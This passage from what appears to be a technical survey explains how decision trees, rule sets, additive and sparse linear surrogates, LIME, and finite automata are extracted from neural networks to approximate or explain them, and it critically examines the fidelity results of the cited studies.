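2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favoring states where a wrong action would be costly.
5. Fit a tree to that set with CART, then return to step 1.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in cross-validation.

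The weights in step 4 address the problem that Craven found with the elevators. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to several agents acting together, gives the weight of a state *s* as

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

*V(s)* is the expected total reward if the network chooses every action from *s* onward. *Q(s, a)* is the expected total reward if the next action is *a* and the network chooses the rest. If the network's choice would yield 10 and the worst action 9.9, the state has a weight of 0.1. If the worst action would yield 2, the weight is 8, and the state is 80 times as likely to enter the training set. The tree's few splits can then go to the decisions that matter most.

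VIPER is designed to produce a policy that engineers can verify, since a tree's threshold tests are much easier to check formally than a network. But the proof applies only to the tree, so it helps only if the tree replaces the network. The weighting also makes the tree better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it, because it allows lower fidelity wherever the choice of action has little effect on the reward.

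VIPER's trees may still be hard to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing trees with many nodes. A person can trace the tests in such a tree that led to an action but couldn't work out the action without a computer.

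### Extracting rules layer by layer

TREPAN and VIPER use only the network's outputs. Other methods use the activations of its hidden units to build rules that connect one layer to the next. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) demonstrates this on a small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

Their system works backward from the output. It records the activations of the second hidden layer for every training example and uses C5.0, a successor to C4.5, to find rules that predict the answer from them. C5.0 finds that the answer is 0 when a particular unit's activation is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. The system then looks for rules that predict this condition from the first hidden layer, and finds that it holds when a particular unit's activation there is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. A final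 round finds that the first of these two conditions holds when both inputs are 0, and the second when both are 1. Chained together, the rules give 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ, which is what the network computes.

There is only weak evidence that these rules describe the network's internal steps. C5.0 needed only one of the four units in the first layer, but the network's second layer may depend on all four. Trieu and Son list the activations of all four units, and each of the other three separates the cases just as well, since its activations for equal inputs all fall between its activations for unequal ones. The rules show that the information is present in one unit, but they don't establish that the network uses it there. Testing this would require ablating that unit and checking whether the output changes as the rules predict.

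Trieu and Son also tested larger networks on 1,000 artificial examples with ten features, only two of which affected the answer. Their best program was 94.0% accurate, compared with 96.3% for its network and 84.4% for an ordinary decision tree. On a harder task with three relevant features, the programs reached 81% to 83%, compared with 90% to 92% for the networks and 52.3% for the tree.

Trieu and Son's measure of fidelity compares the two models' overall accuracy instead of how often they agree on individual cases. Models with accuracies of 96.3% and 94.0% could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases. On the harder task, the network scored 91.9% and the program 83.4%, so they could agree on as few as 75.3% of cases. The system also fits its output rules to the true training labels instead of the network's answers, so it may correct some of the network's errors, which a faithful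 copy would repeat.

Another problem is that the program grows in proportion to the network. Trieu and Son acknowledge that a person may struggle to inspect it, and suggest using it for analysis instead. They found that few hidden units mattered much in the extracted rules, so they tried a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128, and accuracy did not fall. But their 16-unit network had also done nearly as well as the largest, so the task may have been easy for small networks.

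*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which uses the hidden layers in parallel to build several classifiers instead of working back through the layers one at a time. It then combines the classifiers into one set of rules that connect inputs directly to answers. On six tasks, ECLAIRE produced fewer rules than earlier layer-based methods, and its rules were more accurate and more faithful. It also needed far less computing power. However, its results may depend on the particular network. When Trieu and Son tested it on five splits of their data with the same network design, its accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5%.

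### Converting a network exactly

Many networks can be converted into a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. Most current networks use ReLU units or close relatives of them. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. A tree can test whether each unit is on, one by one from the first layer, and store the matching linear function at each leaf.

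Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The tree first tests whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0. If not, both units are off and the output is 0. If so, the tree tests whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. If not, only the first unit is on and the output is x₁ + x₂. Otherwise both are on and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. The tree has three leaves, although two units have four on-off patterns, because the second unit can't be on while the first is off. It matches the network on every input, and building it requires no sampling or fitting.

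The difficulty is size. Twenty hidden units have 2²⁰ on-off patterns, more than a million, and in the worst case the tree needs a leaf for each. Many patterns are impossible when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each unit in a single layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. More generally, *n* units in one layer on *d* inputs give at most

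$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

regions. The limit for 20 units rises quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 211 |
| 5 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

Each test is also hard to read because it compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. TREPAN's tests use separate features, but Craven notes that such trees may not match a network exactly if its decision boundaries aren't parallel to the axes. Exact conversion is therefore practical mainly for very small networks, or for a single input, which requires only one path through the tree and one linear function.

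### Short rules that outperform the network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) obtains rules by evolution instead of growing a tree. The method starts with a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it matches the network's answers. It then combines and alters the rule sets over 200 generations. In one version, a second objective favors rule sets with fewer conditions.

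They tested the method on three medical data sets, using small networks trained only on "middle" patients, whose measurements were all close to typical. The other patients, who had some extreme values, formed the "tail" and served as unfamiliar inputs. They set the middle at 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The table gives results for the version that favors short rule sets, with accuracy measured against the true labels.

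| Data set and share in the middle | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, tail | Rules, tail | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 91.8% | 98.7% | 93.0% | 2.5 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.0 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 5.1 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 5.8 |
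| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.2% | 10.1 |

The rules outperformed the network on tail patients in seven of nine comparisons, though the differences for diabetes were small. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that concise rules capture general principles and omit noise in the training data. A simpler explanation may be that more extreme measurements are often stronger evidence for the same diagnosis, and a threshold rule gives the same answer however far a measurement is past the threshold.

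It is also unclear how much the network's answers improve the short rules. Short rule sets evolved directly on the true labels did better on tail patients than those evolved to match the network in five of the nine comparisons. When nothing kept the rules short, the rules evolved to match the network did better in eight of nine comparisons, but they averaged between 39 and 197 conditions.

Kodavanti and colleagues also ran an experiment that assumed the training data was no longer available. They drew each feature at random from its full range and used the network to label the results. The rules extracted this way were less accurate. In one breast cancer test, accuracy on middle patients fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. The researchers suspect that the network was unreliable where it had little training data and that the rules reproduced its mistakes. If so, these rules may match the network's behavior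 on unusual inputs better than the more accurate ones do. Checking this would require measuring how often the rules agree with the network, but the paper reports only accuracy.

The rules' better accuracy on unusual patients is useful if they replace the network, but it makes them a poor explanation of the network. In the first row of the table, the network misclassified 24.1% of tail patients and the rules only 7.5%. Even if the network also misclassified all of those 7.5%, the rules would repeat less than a third of its errors. A doctor who used the rules to learn when the network is unsafe would miss most of its errors on these patients.

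## Fitting additive and sparse linear surrogates

A decision tree has to approximate a gradual effect, such as risk that rises steadily with age, with a series of steps. An additive surrogate, which adds up a constant and one learned curve per feature, can represent the same effect with one smooth curve:

$$g(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i).$$

To calculate a prediction for a 60-year-old patient, a reader finds the height of the age curve at 60, does the same for every other feature, and adds the heights to the constant. The builder can also include pairwise terms, $h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, which let the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. But 20 features form 190 pairs, so a readable surrogate can include only a few of them.

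A linear surrogate is an additive surrogate whose curves are all straight lines, so each feature needs only one weight. With thousands of features, even that is too much to read. A sparse linear surrogate therefore sets most of the weights to zero. The usual method, the lasso, adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - b - w\cdot x^{(i)}\bigr)^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|.$$

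Here *f* is the original network, *b* the constant and *w* the weights. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the penalty moves every weight toward zero by α/2, and any weight smaller than that becomes exactly zero. With α = 0.5, for example, weights of 1 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0. Because the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, some builders use it only to choose the features and then refit the weights without it.

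### A worked example

Suppose a network computes f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and each input is either 1 or −1. The table compares the network with two additive surrogates.

| x₁ | x₂ | f | x₁ + x₂ + 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the data contain only cases where x₁ = x₂, the product x₁x₂ is always 1, so the surrogate x₁ + x₂ + 1 matches the network exactly. Testing it on more data of the same kind would also show perfect fidelity. But at (1, −1) it gives 1 where the network gives −1. The surrogates 2x₁ + 1 and 2x₂ + 1 also fit the same data perfectly, although each uses only one feature. An L1 penalty doesn't determine which of the three is fitted, because the absolute values of each one's weights sum to 2.

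An additive surrogate can't exactly reproduce a network that computes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where each input is −1 or 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the best additive fit is x₁ + x₂, which is off by 1 for every combination. The network's output has a variance of 3 and the surrogate's mean squared error is 1, so the surrogate explains two thirds of the variance. More data wouldn't improve the fit, but adding the pairwise term x₁x₂ would make it exact.

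Real data usually fall between these extremes. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in 90% of cases, and each is 1 half the time, the best additive fit is x₁ + x₂ + 0.8. This fit explains 91% of the variance, but when the inputs differ, it gives 0.8 and the network gives −1. A builder should therefore measure fidelity separately on unusual combinations of features, because large errors there can have little effect on the overall score.

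### Distilling a network into curves

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted additive surrogates to networks for tabular data. They fitted the curves by minimizing the squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's outputs on the network's training examples, using logits for classification. One version builds the curves from small decision trees, cycling repeatedly through the features and improving one feature's curve at a time. The other uses splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The two versions gave similar results.

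To check the curves against a known answer, they trained networks on an artificial function that adds up the separate effects of eight features and ignores two others. A large network, with two layers of 512 units, had a root mean squared error of 0.14, and a small one, with a single layer of eight units, had an error of 0.48. The large network's curves closely followed the true ones except at sharp changes, while the small network's curves captured only their general shape. Both surrogates gave the irrelevant features nearly flat curves. The difference between the two sets of curves is good evidence that they describe the networks, because a method that simply recovered the pattern in the data would have produced the same curves for both.

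The researchers also used the curves to predict where the networks would be wrong. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on inputs where its curves differed from the true ones, and the small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 on inputs where its curves matched the true ones. Both changes were in the predicted direction but small.

A second artificial function included interactions, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. One interaction, x₁x₂, did not change the curve for x₂ because it averages to zero over x₁. Another, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, averages to 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃, and the curve for x₄ gained a peak of that shape. An interaction can therefore disappear from the curves or look like the effect of a single feature. The surrogates typically differed from the network by 0.35, more than the network's own error of 0.21.

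The size of this problem varied on real data. The table shows results for the large networks on two regression tasks.

| Task | Network's error | Surrogate's error | Typical difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |

The bike rental surrogate differs from its network by more than twice the network's own error, so its curves leave out much of what the network learned. The distilled curves still matched the large networks better than curves from three other methods on all five data sets. One of those methods, partial dependence, sets a feature to the same value in every example, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. On the loan data, the partial dependence curves differed from the network by 3.85.

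Tan and colleagues also altered real data to see whether the curves would change as expected. They added 1 to the true answer for every bike rental example with humidity between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The new humidity curve had a bump of about 1 in that range.

The curves also showed unexpected behavior in a network trained on credit data from the scoring company FICO. For 16 features, the network's output was supposed to move in only one direction as the feature increased. Fifteen of the curves did so, but the curve for months since the applicant last opened an account rose when it should have fallen. When the researchers varied that feature directly in the network's inputs, the output rose for 70% of applicants. The curve therefore matched the average effect but did not describe the other 30% of applicants.

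### Sparse linear copies of a whole network

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) builds linear surrogates for DR-CAML, a network that reads a patient's hospital discharge summary and estimates the probability of each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. The paper fits a separate linear model for each code, using an L1 penalty (α = 0.0001) and no information about the true codes. Each model predicts the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability from the words in the summary, ignoring their order.

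The table compares the surrogates with DR-CAML and with linear models trained on the true codes. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a given code above a random patient without it.

| Measured against the true codes | Linear models trained on true codes | Surrogates | DR-CAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.596 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| F1, all decisions pooled | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.536 |
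| Correct codes among the top eight | 54.7% | 48.3% | 70.1% |

For a given code, the surrogates rank patients almost as well as DR-CAML does, but they are much worse at choosing the codes for a given patient. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the surrogates' outputs are not true probabilities, so a fixed cutoff of 0.5 works poorly for them, and partly because each surrogate predicts its code independently. They also found this gap when they measured fidelity by treating DR-CAML's decisions as the correct answers. The surrogates' average AUC was 0.980, but their pooled F1 was only 0.416. The researchers recommend checking that the surrogate and the network agree on a prediction before using the surrogate to explain it.

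A surrogate with high fidelity can also have poor accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines a network's linearity score as the share of the variance in its outputs that a linear surrogate explains. A network that predicted medical insurance costs scored 0.9186, but its surrogate explained only 67% of the variance in the true costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on those costs.

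Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the nonlinear part of its function, which the surrogate leaves out. That explains why the surrogate is worse than the network, but not why it is worse than the other linear model, which can't represent the nonlinear part either. The surrogate must also have copied some of the network's mistakes. If both linear models are least-squares fits and all the scores use the same data, the 11-point gap between them is the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. That would be about 85% of the network's total error of 13 points. The result may therefore reflect a poorly fitted network more than a general weakness of linear surrogates.

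Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and in the highest-income tenth. The surrogate was less accurate than the network in the middle range but more accurate in the highest-income tenth, so its fidelity did not indicate which model would be more accurate.

### Fitting a line near one input

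If no linear surrogate fits the whole network, one may still fit it near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method for this called LIME. To explain a network's answer about a document, it works as follows:

1. Represent the document by the words it contains.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting random words, and record the network's output for each.
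3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Use the lasso to choose a small number of words, then fit their weights by weighted least squares.

For an image, LIME removes patches of similar pixels instead of words. In general, it looks for the surrogate *g* that minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

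Here *x* is the input to explain, *z* is an altered copy, *z′* lists the words or patches still present, and *D* is a distance. Ω limits the number of words or patches in the surrogate, and σ is the width of the neighborhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that one decision depended on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The surrogate doesn't need to fit the classifier very precisely to reveal a suspicious word like this.

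The exact weights are less dependable because they vary with σ. Suppose again that f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, but with the inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At a point where x₂ = −2, increasing x₁ by 1 changes the output by 1 + x₂ = −1. If we explain the output at that point using samples from the same distribution, weighted as in LIME, the fitted weight on x₁ is 1 − 4/(2 + σ²).

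| Width σ | Weight on x₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.78 |
| 1 | −0.33 |
| 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.96 |

On average, x₁ lowers the output in a narrow neighborhood, raises it in a wide one, and has no effect in one of intermediate width. All three results are correct because each averages over a different region.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found the same kind of sign change in a model trained on wine data. They analyzed LIME's standard version for tables, which divides each feature's range into four bins. A sample gets less weight the more of its features fall outside the original input's bins. They give the default kernel width as √(0.75*d*) for *d* features, at which a sample outside the original's bins in every feature still has 51% of the maximum weight. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√*d*, which would lower that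 weight to 41%. With either width, samples far from the original strongly influence the supposedly local fit.

If the neighborhood is very narrow, however, only samples in the same bins as the original affect the fit. LIME's simplified representation treats these samples as identical, so every feature's weight approaches zero. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend a large width. There is no widely accepted way to choose the width, according to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024). A sensible precaution is to repeat the fit at several widths and distrust any weight that changes sign. *Context-Adaptive Inference* also recommends reporting how the builder defined the neighborhood, what share of test cases had an acceptable local fit, and where local and global surrogates disagree.

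More flexible local surrogates can reduce the error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* combines nonlinear surrogates with a different sampling method and reports significantly better local fidelity than LIME on every data set and classifier it tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with decision trees, and *SymTorch* (2026) replaces it with formulas. But a better fit within a neighborhood doesn't determine how large that neighborhood should be.

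### Dividing the inputs into regions

A local fit can also give weight to features that the network doesn't use for the input being explained. Suppose a network uses only x₁ and x₂ when x₆ is negative, and only x₃ and x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with a negative x₆, changing x₃ has no effect. But LIME's samples include some with a positive x₆, where x₃ does matter, so LIME may give x₃ a nonzero weight. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that LIME and local Shapley values both have this problem, even with independent features and exact calculations. The paper instead proposes grouping inputs for which the same features matter and giving every input in a group the same explanation.

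Model-based trees also divide the inputs into regions, but they fit a surrogate in each. Each leaf holds a small model, usually a linear one, instead of the single answer an ordinary decision tree would give. To build the tree, an algorithm fits a linear model to all the examples, finds the split that most improves the fit, and repeats this on each side. One split on x₁ is enough to copy the four-point example exactly, because the network computes 1 + 2x₂ when x₁ is 1 and always outputs −1 when x₁ is −1.

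*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for building model-based trees. SLIM tries every possible split. MOB, CTree and GUIDE first use statistical tests to choose a feature, then look for the best place to split it. The experiments used artificial data with three or four features, and the trees were fitted to regression models and collections of decision trees, so the results may not carry over fully to neural networks.

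In one test, the true function was linear within each of four regions. SLIM and GUIDE needed only four leaves, while MOB and CTree often split on a less useful feature and needed many more. The researchers recommend SLIM and GUIDE for data with distinct subgroups, although their trees can vary more from one sample to the next.

In another test, the true function was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single linear model can explain 85% of this function's variance. SLIM's trees explained about 96.5% of the variance in the outputs of the regression model they copied with two leaves, and 99.95% with about 16. Each split lets the tree follow the changing effect of x₂ more closely, but gives the reader another linear model to compare. An additive surrogate with a pairwise term for x₂ and x₃ could represent the function exactly. Herbinger and colleagues recommend considering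 such a surrogate when features interact smoothly.

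## Extracting finite automata from sequence models

Trees and additive models need a fixed list of features, so they don't suit a network that reads sequences of any length. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state and computes a new one from the old one and the latest symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

After the last symbol, a classifier turns the hidden state into an answer, such as accepting or rejecting the string. A finite automaton also moves from state to state as it reads symbols, but has a limited number of states, so a person can draw it as a diagram.

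### Three kinds of automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: a finite set of states *Q*, an alphabet of symbols Σ, a start state *q₀*, a set of accepting states *F*, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for every state and symbol. To read a string, the automaton starts in *q₀*, follows one transition per symbol, and accepts if it ends in a state in *F*. For example, a DFA with two states, "even" and "odd", can recognize the parity language, which is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. It starts in "even", switches state at each 1, stays in the same state at each 0, and accepts if it ends in "odd". A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

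A Moore machine replaces the accepting states with an output for each state, so it can give more than two answers. It suits a network trained on a task such as predicting which symbols could come next. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each transition. In the versions that describe language models, this number is the probability of the next symbol, and multiplying the numbers along a path gives the probability that a string begins with those symbols.

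### Grouping hidden states

The oldest extraction method, which Giles and colleagues introduced in the early 1990s, treats similar hidden states as one state. The version that Omlin and Giles published in 1996 works as follows:

1. Divide the space of possible hidden states into cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state the start state.
3. Feed the network each symbol of the alphabet from there, and record which cell each new hidden state falls in.
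4. Do the same from every new cell, and stop exploring a path when it reaches a cell already visited.

The first hidden state to reach a cell determines the cell's answer and all its transitions. If the cell also contains a hidden state that the network treats differently, the automaton will be wrong about that one. Smaller cells make this less likely, but they split what could be one automaton state into many.

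Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into *q* equal intervals, which gives *q^d* cells for *d* units. With two intervals per unit, a network with 8 units, like theirs, has 256 cells, and one with 50 units has more than 10¹⁵. Later researchers used clustering methods such as k-means, which sorts sampled hidden states into *k* groups. This keeps the automaton small, but the builder must choose *k* in advance. Builders try several settings and keep the automaton that best matches the network.

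Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried splitting the hidden state space into cells by dividing each unit's range in two. After 1,000 seconds the exploration was still unfinished, often with more than 60,000 states, although their own method found small, accurate automata for the same networks within 30 seconds. The unfinished automata were often over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. The high accuracy may also mean little, because there were so many cells that nearly every hidden state visited could have had its own.

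### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds an automaton using two kinds of query, without grouping hidden states. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and the builder answers it by running the network. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

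L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the network's output for the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state, because no suffix tried so far separates them. L* extends each known state by every symbol in the alphabet, and any extension with a new row becomes a new state. Once every extension matches a known state, L* builds a candidate automaton.

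Suppose a network has learned parity. L* starts with the empty string as its only prefix and only suffix. The network rejects the empty string and 0, so they share a state, but it accepts 1, which becomes a second state. L* then extends 1 by each symbol.

| Prefix | Network's answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | even |
| 0 | reject | even |
| 1 | accept | odd |
| 10 | accept | odd |
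| 11 | reject | even |

Both extensions match known states, so L* proposes the two-state parity machine after five membership queries. (The names "even" and "odd" are ours, since L* only has the rows.)

These five answers don't prove that the network computes parity. A network that accepts a string when the number of 1s leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3 would give the same five answers. The equivalence query has to return a counterexample such as 111, which the parity machine accepts and this network rejects. L* then adds the suffix 1 to its table. The network accepts 1 but rejects 111, so the empty string and 11 now have different rows, and 11 becomes the third state that makes the automaton correct.

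### Finding counterexamples

Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because no one can compare a network and an automaton on infinitely many strings. The simplest substitute is to compare them on random strings, an approach that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav credit to Mayr and Yovine (2018) in the *Extended Version* of their paper. It doesn't require access to the network's internals. If the two agree on 299 random strings, the builder can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of such strings. But this guarantee may not be very useful when the network accepts very few strings. For example, most random strings of letters and parentheses are unbalanced, so if a network checks for balanced parentheses, an automaton that rejects every string could still pass the test.

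Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to search for counterexamples. They group the hidden states as Omlin and Giles did, but begin with a single cell. They then explore this coarse automaton and L*'s proposed automaton side by side, noting which proposed state corresponds to each cell. The search can turn up two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the proposed automaton give different answers for a string. That string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
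- Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* never proposes redundant states, so some suffix must lead from those two states to different answers. The researchers add this suffix to both strings and run the network on the results. If the proposed automaton is wrong about either, they have a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network treats the two strings differently, so the cell is too coarse and they split it.

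After each split, they start exploring again. The extraction ends when they find no more conflicts or run out of time. If they run out of time, they keep the latest automaton L* proposed.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, so every state in the automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behavior. But the search can miss counterexamples. Suppose the network computes the remainder after division by 3, L* has proposed the parity machine, and the hidden states for the empty string and 11 are in the same cell. The parity machine also puts them in the same state, so there is no conflict. The search stops at 11, never reaches 111, and accepts the wrong machine. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues make their first split much finer than the rest, dividing the space along the ten dimensions that differ most between the conflicting hidden states. This creates up to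 1,024 cells.

### Flaws in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues tested their method on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s often used as a benchmark. They recovered the correct automaton from all seven networks, in under two seconds each. They then trained networks on random ten-state automata with three symbols. In the main set of nine networks, with hidden sizes from 50 to 500, eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On average, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. In a larger set of 54 experiments, 36 produced an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one, extraction stopped too early and produced a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

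The researchers also trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses among letters. The extracted automata handled parentheses nested up to eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the researchers instead used random strings to look for counterexamples, the automata handled a depth of only two or three and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94%. K-means clustering with up to 100 clusters did no better. Its automata nearly handled a depth of three but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

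One of the counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so the perfect score was little evidence of how the network would treat other strings.

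The email network also shows that a failed extraction can still be useful. After 400 seconds, Weiss and colleagues had no usable automaton. The last one they extracted had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings. But the counterexamples had already revealed the network's mistakes, and a builder can check each mistake by running the network.

### Extracting automata from transformers

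A transformer processes all the symbols in a string at once, so it has no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. They trained the recurrent network to match both the transformer's answers and the activations used to compute them. The table shows some of their results for BERT, a transformer they trained separately on each language.

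| Language | BERT's accuracy | Recurrent network's agreement with BERT | Automaton's agreement with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "000" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No odd-length run of 0s after an odd-length run of 1s | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The automaton was also perfect on every language that BERT learned perfectly. The parity result is strange because the automaton comes from the recurrent network, yet it agrees with BERT almost always, while the recurrent network agrees with BERT only half the time. If Zhang and colleagues used the same strings for both figures, the automaton and the recurrent network must disagree on at least 49.7% of them. BERT may have given nearly every string the same answer, which a one-state automaton could match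 without capturing anything about parity.

This possibility also makes the other figures for unlearned languages hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 50%, but if BERT gives the same answer for 75% of strings, an automaton that always gives that answer will agree with BERT 75% of the time. A fairer baseline would be the percentage of strings for which BERT gives its more common answer.

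The automata for languages that BERT struggled with had around 30 states, though fewer than ten would normally be enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers memorize particular sequences. But the extra states could also come from the recurrent network's errors in imitating BERT. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) make the related objection that the automaton's states correspond to the recurrent network's states rather than the transformer's.

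Adriaensen and Maene argue that the recurrent network is unnecessary because a transformer that recognizes a regular language must compute which state the whole string leads to, even if it doesn't do so one symbol at a time. They therefore apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the activations just before the transformer's output layer, using a version of L* that learns Moore machines.

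Small one-layer transformers were trained on strings of 32 symbols to predict the true automaton's state after each symbol, then tested on strings of 100 symbols. The table gives averages over three runs, measured on the last ten positions. In the grid language, each symbol moves a marker left or right along a row of three squares.

| Language | Training strings | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with transformer | Runs that produced the true machine |
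|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | accepted and rejected | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Three-square grid | accepted and rejected | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | accepted and rejected | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |
| Only 1s | accepted only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | accepted only | 41.7% | 100% | 0 of 3 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the method describes the transformer and not just the language it was supposed to learn. In both languages, one wrong symbol leads to a "garbage state", from which no continuation can make the string acceptable. The transformers were trained only on accepted strings, which never reach this state, and the extracted machines were the true machines without the garbage state. The extracted machines matched the transformers' behavior perfectly, including the mistakes.

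In the parity row, two of the three runs produced the correct parity machine in a quarter of a second or less, although the transformers failed on long strings. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and the search evidently stopped before it reached strings on which they failed. A builder who looked only at the machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer had learned parity. Because extraction can quickly produce a plausible automaton that doesn't match the network, the builder should also test the automaton on strings much longer than those the search explored.

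### Checking for states inside the network

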